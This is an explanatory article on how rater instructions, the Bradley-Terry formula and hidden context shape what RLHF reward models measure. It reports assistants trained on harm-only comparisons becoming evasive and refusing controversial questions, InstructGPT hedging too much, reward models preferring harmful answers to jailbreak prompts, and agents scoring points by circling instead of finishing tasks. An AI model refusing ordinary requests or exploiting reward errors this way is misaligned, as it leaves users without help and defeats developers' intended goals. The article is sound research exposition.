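# Criterion validity in reward modelling: how judgement criteria determine what training signals encode

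## Background: what a reward is meant to measure

Reward modelling is the part of language-model training in which developers turn judgements of a model's answers into numerical scores, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. Criterion validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a measure agrees with an outside standard. It applies to reward modelling because a reward is a measurement. The reward stands in for the intended target, a quality that developers want but cannot observe directly in millions of answers, such as truth or lasting benefit to the user. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares reward models with the metrics that researchers use to evaluate generated text. Both judge quality and aim to agree with human preferences. A metric that misses its target misleads the people who read the results, whereas training on a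 reward with the same flaw changes the model.

### From judgement to training signal

A newly built language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model at this stage, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further rounds of training, two kinds of which use rewards.

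Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps. Developers first train the raw model on example answers until it responds to requests in the expected form. Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person judges which is better, and that choice becomes a label. Developers use many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, using a formula that converts comparisons into scores. In the last step, the language model in training, called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model gives each complete answer one number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

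An unconstrained policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. A multiplier, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 10,000 example answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then 31,000 prompts for the final step. The raters' choices affected that final step only through the reward model.

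In most other uses of reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the task. Lambert describes a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. No such rule exists for most requests to a language model, so developers have to build the reward from judgements and can do this badly.

Some requests can be graded by a rule, or something close to one. For these, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In mathematics, for example, a program called a verifier compares the policy's answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A common family of algorithms then compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If the policy writes eight answers and two pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct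 answers are 0.75 above the average and the other six are 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

Developers often use both methods on one model. Lambert reports that the research institute Ai2 trained its open model Tülu 3 on roughly a million example answers, a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable answers. In RLVR, no person reads the individual answers, but someone still decides what the program should compare, and that decision can fail to reflect the intended target just as a rater's choice can.

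### Agreement with a standard, now or later

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a medical chatbot that his stomach has burned after meals for three weeks, mentions that he takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee, and asks what would help. The policy writes two answers. One is long and kind, recommends smaller meals and an antacid, and reassures him that heartburn is common. The other tells him in four sentences that ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, that he should stop taking it until he has spoken to a doctor, and that he should go to hospital at once if he has black stools or vomits blood. The developers want the reward to track the patient's health, but they ask a rater which answer is more helpful, and the rater picks the long one.

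*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to check a measure of this kind. An investigator gives people a test, obtains a separate measure (the criterion) of the thing of interest for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. If both measurements are taken at about the same time, the correlation measures concurrent validity. For example, a multiple-choice spelling test has concurrent validity if its scores agree with the marks the same pupils get for taking dictation. If the criterion is measured later, the correlation measures predictive validity, which an employer wants from a test given to applicants.

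In the chatbot example, the reward score is the test. Comparing it with a doctor's opinion of the same answers, given the same day, would measure concurrent validity. Comparing it with the state of the patients' stomachs two months later would measure predictive validity. The easiest check is to compare the score with rater choices that the developers held back from the reward model's training. This also measures concurrent validity, with the raters' choices as the criterion, and a reward model that ranks the long answer first passes it.

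### The criterion problem

That last result is only as good as the raters' choices. Psychologists met the same difficulty when testing people for jobs and called it the criterion problem. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) recounts the best-known case, from wartime pilot selection. The US Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. Every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed the training, compared with 23.9 per cent of those in the highest. The tests were excellent predictors of who would finish training.

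Navy psychologists under John Jenkins later looked for a criterion closer to combat. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. None of the tests devised to predict success in training predicted the combat measures "to any marked degree", and the same was true of the Army's combat data. Some of this failure may be statistical, because men who reached combat had already passed selection and training, which narrows the spread of their scores and weakens any correlation. A comrade's opinion is also not the same as skill in combat. The finding is a reason not to assume that a test which predicts training results also predicts fighting ability, but it does not prove that the tests were useless for choosing combat pilots.

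Robert Thorndike, who edited the Army programme's volume on methods, introduced the terms used for this problem. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) calls the final goal of selection or training the ultimate criterion. For a bombardier, it might be to hit the designated target every time under combat conditions. Researchers can almost never measure this, so they use immediate criteria, such as passing the first flying course, and intermediate criteria from later stages. Thorndike counts a superior officer's rating as intermediate even when the officer gives it in the theatre of war, because the air force cares how a man performs, not how his superiors rate him. A rater's opinion of a chatbot's answer is likewise an intermediate criterion. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* quotes Thorndike's 1949 description of the ultimate criterion as "very complex and never completely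 accessible". The measure an organisation uses in its place is called the actual criterion.

An actual criterion can omit something that belongs to the goal, which is called criterion deficiency, or include something that does not, which is called criterion contamination. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), takes these definitions from Brogden and Taylor's *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950). Brown illustrates both with an office assistant whose employer measures typing and punctuality, leaves out written communication and creativity, and lets personal liking and good looks influence the rating.

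In the medical case, the rater's choice is deficient because it ignores the ibuprofen, which may be causing the problem. It is also contaminated if length alone made the first answer seem better. Kindness is harder to classify. If a frightened patient follows advice better when it is given gently, a kind tone serves his health and is part of the target. Sorting an answer's features into relevant and irrelevant therefore requires defining the target first. SIOP also lists a third fault, which is giving relevant elements the wrong weight. For example, a rater might notice the ibuprofen warning and approve of it, but still choose based on tone.

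Thorndike warns against building a predictor on a criterion that is only partly relevant. A vocabulary test, he writes, might predict grades in gunnery school well but be useless for picking good combat gunners, because it predicts the part of the grades that has nothing to do with shooting. Checking the test against grades would not reveal the problem. A reward model can fail in the same way. If raters tend to prefer long answers, a reward model that did little more than count words could agree with their choices fairly often without measuring whether the answers helped anyone.

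### The standard on paper and the standard in use

Reward modelling needs a distinction between stated and applied criteria, which the pilots' psychologists could mostly do without. The stated criterion is the developers' instruction to the rater to pick the more helpful answer. The applied criterion is whatever actually decides the rater's choice, and it is the one the labels record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three raters have followed the instruction, but in the medical case the second reading favours the long answer and the third probably favours the short one.

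Automatic checks can also measure something different from what their developers describe. A developer may describe a verifier as testing whether a medical exam question was answered correctly, while the program tests whether the last letter in the output matches the answer key. These tests give different results when the policy guesses the right letter, or when it gives the right diagnosis in words instead of as a letter.

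Repeating the measurement will not expose this kind of gap. Reliability is the consistency of a measure, such as whether the same rater would choose the same way next month or whether different raters agree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look highly reliable, because their answers express a stable preference, though about a different quality from the one intended. If ten raters prefer the long answer today and again in a month, the reliability is perfect even though the patient is still taking ibuprofen.

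A measure still needs some reliability, because one that varies at random cannot correlate with anything. Thorndike nevertheless thought low reliability a much less serious fault. Chance errors only weaken a relationship, and a larger sample makes up for that, whereas irrelevant influences that recur can make a relationship appear where none exists. His argument is sound for chance errors, but disagreement between raters is often not due to chance. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports experts' ratings of chatbot answers on mental health. On one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, which means roughly that differences between the answers accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The experts disagreed most over suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to experts working from different frameworks.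 It objects to the usual remedy of averaging the ratings, arguing that the average matches no expert's actual judgement.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar pattern in two existing sets of ratings, where inconsistency leaned in particular directions and did not cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. More labels of the same kind would not have corrected that. They acknowledge that many comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, probably do rest on stable preferences. The problem is concentrated in contested or value-laden questions.

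### Checking the standard against a better one

A doubtful criterion can be checked against a better one, but the better one may be doubtful too. The developers could have a doctor review the rater's choice. The doctor would probably catch the ibuprofen, but would also be making a judgement, and without examining the patient. The developers might then check the doctor's review against recovery, but heartburn often fades by itself, and a patient who gets well may have ignored the advice. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for the attempt to relate every criterion to some more ultimate standard. In their example, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient as rigid is supposed to validate a drawing test. The psychiatrist was swayed towards "rigid" by seeing the patient lean over to straighten a desk blotter, so on that evidence the rating is no better than the test.

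For Thorndike, the regress ends when people decide by argument what the ultimate criterion is, since there is nothing further to measure it against. They then judge the available substitutes partly by data and largely by reasoning about how close they come to it. Cronbach and Meehl instead propose construct validation, which gives up the search for a single master criterion. Researchers state what quality the score is supposed to reflect, work out what else should be true if it does, and test those predictions. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, later included criterion validity in this broader idea, along with the social consequences of using the scores. On either view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the instrument that produces it, so the same reward score can be a good measure of what raters like on first reading and a poor measure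 of what helps patients.

Construct validation also allows a measure to become more trusted than the standard it was first judged by. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch, because there is evidence for its accuracy that touch could not provide. Samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and the readings had a nearly linear relationship with the pressure of a gas. A reward model might similarly improve on its raters, since training on thousands of them may average out their individual errors. But if developers have compared the model only with further rater choices, they have no such independent evidence.

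Developers can test what a reward measures by changing the answers it scores. If a medical chatbot's reward measures benefit to the patient, then deleting a warning about ibuprofen from a short answer should lower the answer's score, and adding three sentences of padding should not raise it. When a prediction like this fails, the fault may be in the reward or in the developers' idea of what benefits a patient, and the failed prediction alone doesn't show which.

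## How comparisons become a reward score

A rater's choice shows which of two answers they preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer, including those nobody has compared. Developers usually derive these scores from raters' choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

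### The formula and its loss

The model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Rearranging the formula shows that the score difference equals the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. In the heartburn case, suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the long, kind answer to the short one that warns about ibuprofen. The log-odds are ln(70/30), or 0.85, so the long answer should score 0.85 higher. That difference measures how reliably the long answer wins under the criterion the raters applied, not how much it benefits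 health or even how helpful it is.

To build the reward model, as Lambert sets out, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. They then adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

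The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below, so wrongly ordered pairs change the model most. If judgements split 70–30 between two answers, the average loss is lowest when the more often chosen answer scores about 0.85 points higher.

Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing in either formula. Because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, the labels determine scores only up to an arbitrary constant, which can differ for each prompt. So a score of 4 for an answer about heartburn and 1 for an answer about tax does not show that the first answer is better. This does little harm when an algorithm compares each score with the average score for the same prompt, because the constant cancels out.

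The labels also omit the reason for each choice. A training example contains a prompt, two answers and a mark for the winner, and it is usually the only evidence about those two answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. Its ranking of 130 models used more than 1.7 million votes, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, N answers typically take part in only N/2 comparisons, so a reward model can only score an answer by the features it shares with other answers that won or lost. If kind answers also tend to be long, either feature could explain why they win, and the labels don't determine which one the score will depend on.

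### What the formula assumes about raters

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the one with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with the same spread for every pair of answers. Under these assumptions, raters share one standard and differ only by noise, so a 60–40 split means that two answers are close in value, not that 60 per cent of raters apply one standard and 40 per cent another.

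Developers can fit the formula whether or not this is true. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit then finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the raters' actual choice frequencies. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight, so the scores depend on which pairs the developers collected as well as on what the raters thought of them.

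### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the objective the rater was given or a passing lapse of judgement. Raters who interpret "helpful" differently also create hidden context, because the reward model receives their labels but not their interpretations.

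Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited, the fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. The result holds because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins.

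Suppose there are three answers to the heartburn question. X is long and kind but has no warning, Y is fairly kind and has a full warning, and Z is curt with a partial warning. Sixty per cent of raters judge by warmth and rank them X, Y, Z. The other 40 per cent judge by safety and rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
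| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

X beats each rival 60 to 40, yet Y gets the highest score. Fitting the formula to these win rates, with Z set at 0, gives scores of 1.24 for X and 1.55 for Y. Those scores imply that Y beats X 58 per cent of the time, but it actually wins only 40 per cent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

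Here the failure is welcome, because Y contains the full warning. But the same percentages could come from a different set of answers, with 60 per cent of raters judging by safety and 40 per cent by warmth. X is now a curt, complete warning, Y is a kind answer with a vague warning, and Z is a cheerful answer that recommends more ibuprofen. Y still gets the top score, although most raters preferred X. This happens only because Z is included. Without Z, X would beat Y by 60 to 40. The alternatives in RLHF are whatever answers the policy happened to write, so a bad answer can change which of the better ones scores highest.

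Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 0.4 and X would come first.

Comparisons also omit how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. Students would be better off on average with the information, but the comparisons show only that most prefer an answer without it. The paper proves that no method can always rank answers correctly by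 average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. It also shows that the ordinary fit ranks them correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition may roughly hold where raters share a standard and make occasional mistakes, but it does not hold in the Pell Grant example.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

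Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty, and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The helpfulness model did so for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7 per cent and the combined model for 25.1 per cent. Using the harmlessness model alone would not have solved the problem, because it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The raters had applied explicit criteria, but pooling the labels removed the information about which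 criterion each label reflected.

### Reward collected, or regret

A different ambiguity can arise, even if all the raters agree, when they judge a stretch of behaviour, such as several moves in a game or several turns of a conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two criteria that raters might apply. One is partial return, the total reward collected during the stretch. The other is regret, which is how much the decisions in the stretch reduced the total reward the agent could expect, compared with the best course available at the start.

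A delivery van loses one point for every step until it reaches its depot. In one clip it drives two steps towards the depot, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a formula based on partial return predicts that raters will split evenly. But the van in the second clip has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started, so that clip has a regret of 4, against 0 for the first. With regret as its input, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98 per cent of raters will prefer the first clip.

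The advantage function breaks regret down into single steps. In a situation s, the advantage of an action a is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* is the total reward to expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, and V* is the total to expect from acting as well as possible from the outset. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a whole stretch is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

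For both criteria, the same training procedure fits a function that scores single steps so that the total scores explain the raters' choices. This function approximates the reward if raters judged by partial return, and the advantage if they judged by regret. A reward covers only the present step, so an agent must plan ahead to collect as much as possible. An advantage already accounts for the future, so the agent should just pick the highest-scoring action each time. If it did that with a reward, it might turn aside for a coin worth 1 point instead of taking a step that would let it reach a depot worth 50 on the next move.

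Knox and colleagues study the opposite mistake, using an advantage function as a reward. If the function is exact, the mistake is mostly harmless because the same behaviour remains optimal and only the planning effort is wasted. But a learned function has errors, and its arbitrary constant then affects what the agent does. If the constant is too high, the agent can gain points by going round in circles without finishing its task. If it is too low, the agent loses points at every step and does best to finish as early as possible, even when it should continue. The researchers ran 1,080 trials in small grid worlds. In 75 of them, treating the learned function as a reward performed differently from treating it as an advantage, and this account correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding clips that continued past the end of the task, where nothing more can be won or lost,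 reduced the error in the constant but did not remove it.

People seem to judge by something closer to regret than to partial return. The group's earlier paper, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that regret described human choices better. It also proved that unlimited regret-based labels identify the best policies, whereas labels based on partial return are not guaranteed to.

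Developers commonly train chatbots as if the conversation ended after each reply. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards should add up over a conversation. If raters are judging how good a decision each reply is, the score is an advantage, and picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. In the heartburn case, the best first reply might be to ask which medicines the man takes. The question brings no relief by itself, so a rater looking for immediate benefit would mark it down, while a rater judging the decision would favour it.

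### Steering raters towards the assumed criterion

Developers who know which criterion their formula assumes can try to get raters to apply it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate how well each criterion predicted people's choices.

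The researchers tried three interventions. The first showed each path's partial return or regret next to it. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, either in the same game or in a new one with different rewards. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

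| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 (return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train, new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

The display worked, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what developers are trying to learn. Training is more practical, although learning to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired people out, and note that the control group was already judging largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question is the easiest option, but its effects are the least predictable. In a version of the game with random teleportation,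 the researchers tried the decision-making question again alongside a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly increased agreement with the criterion it was written to elicit. The new question significantly moved people towards regret, although the researchers had written it to elicit something else.

Closer agreement with a criterion usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained in partial return applied it consistently, yet rewards learned from their choices in the same game performed worse than those from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the weakness proved in 2022, which is that partial return labels may not identify the right reward. Most of these groups were very small. Since all participants had been taught what counted as success, the experiments show that instructions can change how people turn a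 known goal into choices, but they don't address raters who disagree about the goal, as the warmth and safety raters do.

### Richer models of disagreement

Another response is to replace the formula with one that allows for differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. On the Anthropic data, this method detected the mixed criteria without information about which half each label came from. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in score when the model learned from helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels alone, and 53 per cent with the combined data.

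The ranges also helped against jailbreaks. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, another version of the method preferred the harmful answer for 13.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. But when they used the average of the range, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1 per cent of prompts, more often than the ordinary model did. The benefit came from penalising disputed answers. This helps with jailbreaks, where the disputed answer is the harmful one, but it could also lower the score of the Pell Grant advice.

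A richer model cannot recover information that the labels never contained. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split between two answers has at least three possible explanations. All the raters may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone may think the answers equal and pick one only because the form requires it. Developers should respond differently to each, but anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases. Asking the same people again reveals a firm division, because raters then repeat their own choices more often than they agree with one another. Allowing raters to answer "neither" reveals ties, and both measures are needed to tell all three cases apart.

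Repeated questions can also give some idea of how strongly people feel. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) starts from an earlier result that one comparison per user cannot reveal which option has the highest average benefit, however many users take part. If each user repeats comparisons, developers can estimate the strength of a preference from how consistent the choices are. With a good method, halving the gap between two options adds only a fixed number of repeats. But the calculation assumes that every user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same known level of noise, and that each repeat is independent. A rater who remembers their first choice and sticks to it would appear to care more than they do. Existing datasets may also have too few votes per user. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000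 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

Even raters who share a standard can produce wrong reward scores if some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time, but they notice C's faults more easily beside B, so they prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but B's average win rate is 64 per cent and A's is 60 per cent, so B gets the higher score.

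Xing models the log-odds of each choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention to it. Any proposed set of true values can reproduce the observed choice rates exactly if the default tendencies are chosen to fit. Developers therefore cannot find out which proposal is correct by training a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind. They need either defensible assumptions about attention and defaults or evidence from outside the labels, such as how long raters took to decide.

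How well the formula fits is not a reliable guide either. If a single score explains all the choices, the leads must add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Xing tested this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes and found that inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. The departure is statistically clear but small, and pooling different voters and prompts could have caused it. But the test would not detect a consistent bias. If raters give every concise answer the same small advantage whatever its content, the leads still add up, and the formula includes that advantage in the score.

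## What raters are asked, and how they answer

Every label used to train a reward model is a rater's answer to a question. Developers word the question, decide whether raters compare responses or score them one at a time, and write the instructions for difficult cases. Each of these choices can change which response raters prefer, even if the raters and responses stay the same.

### Which criterion comes first

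OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT and gave them different priorities at different stages, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For the labels used to train the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation of the finished policy, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

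The reason was that putting harmlessness first requires a model to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had not decided when it should refuse. Risk varies by application, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

Under the evaluation instructions, raters should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They should choose the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes field such as medical advice, legal advice or therapy. The heartburn question is medical, so this exception does not apply, and a rater who notices the ibuprofen should pick the short answer with the warning. The training instructions do not determine which answer to pick, because a rater who puts helpfulness first must still decide whether reassurance or a warning helps more.

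Telling raters to reward epistemic humility, which means being open about uncertainty, may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for such hedging. If so, the raters did as they were told, and the reward came to favour hedging even where the answer is obvious. The researchers call for more study of how instructions affect labels and models.

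OpenAI also dropped a question that asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It was replaced with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. These are easier to answer, but a text can be harmful even if the answer to every one is no.

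### Separate questions about help and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. For one dataset, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Anthropic mostly let the workers define both terms by intuition, hoping that a variety of views would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Its researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own and found that they matched only about 63 per cent of the time.

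When raters are asked only which of two replies is more harmful, evasive replies do well, because a refusal is rarely the more harmful one and usefulness doesn't count. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant trained on such judgements often refused controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness. The workers had answered the question correctly, but the question suffered from criterion deficiency because it covered only part of what Anthropic wanted, which was an assistant that would decline a harmful request, explain why and stay useful.

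The questions also affected which conversations the data contained. Each chosen reply became part of the conversation, so behaviour tended to get worse over the conversations in the harm dataset and better over those in the helpfulness dataset. Anthropic believed this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and advised other developers to have raters choose the more beneficial reply for both datasets.

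For a later evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The models compared included an older one trained only on helpfulness labels and another trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The researchers say these two models' harmlessness scores would have been further apart without the new instruction. Harmlessness scores from this evaluation therefore measure something different from those collected under the original question, although both have the same name.

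Developers can also ask a single question that covers both helpfulness and safety. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65 per cent of the time on a single question, compared with 69.00 per cent on a question about helpfulness alone and 66.53 per cent on one about safety alone. A single question leaves each rater to decide how much help makes up for how much risk. With separate questions, developers make that decision themselves when they combine the scores. Separate questions made the ratings more reliable, but Anthropic's experience suggests that raters answering a separate safety question can still reward evasion.

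### Facts and verdicts

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's judgements of rule violations match what factual reports imply. For example, if a school bans meals with a high sugar content, any meal that raters describe as high in sugar should break the rule. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments, each of which banned three features. One group of participants said which of the features a photo or comment had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each set of rules, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

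The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, while people judging whether something broke a rule tended to give it the benefit of the doubt. The gap between the two groups was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was largest where the facts were debatable. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual group disagreed with the rest, 63 per cent received significantly different labels from the two groups.

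The researchers tested several other explanations. The difference remained when they told the factual group the purpose of the exercise, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office. Verdicts did not change significantly when the researchers asked about compliance instead of violation, or when they changed whether the verdict came before or after the facts. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks, since a wrong factual answer only misdescribes a photo, while a wrong verdict could harm somebody. The experiment does not test this directly.

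Models trained on the factual labels were also stricter than people who had judged the rule directly. Their accuracy in predicting those people's verdicts fell by about as much as if 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels had been corrupted. For comments, training on verdicts instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.54 per cent, compared with 2.12 per cent from switching to a larger model.

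These models classified photos and comments and did not supply rewards to a chatbot. The study also used verdicts as the correct answers, which put the factual labels at a disadvantage. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should apply a rule by establishing the facts first or by judging the case as a whole, but a developer has to choose. A reward built from factual questions will be too strict if the intended target is what people would condemn, and one built from verdicts will be too lenient if the target is the literal rule.

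### Ratings and rankings

Raters can score each answer separately (a rating) or choose between answers (a ranking). In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same answers. They converted ratings on a seven-point scale into comparisons, in which the higher-rated answer won and equal ratings counted as a tie. In 500 comparisons by people, the two methods gave the same result only 40.6 per cent of the time.

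Most of the mismatches involved ties. In 45 per cent of comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2 per cent. Ties are common on a seven-point scale, particularly when raters give most answers similar scores, and about 80 per cent of these answers scored above 4.

Some disagreement would have occurred even without a change of method, because raters differ. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Under the same scoring, agreement between ratings and rankings was 63.1 per cent. The human figures are therefore weak evidence that the method caused the mismatch.

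The researchers also used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a rater, which removes differences between people. Its ratings and rankings matched in 42 per cent of 42,000 comparisons and gave opposite winners in 8.9 per cent. People's explanations also suggest that rating or ranking answers can change what they look for. In one case, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring the answers individually marked the first one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

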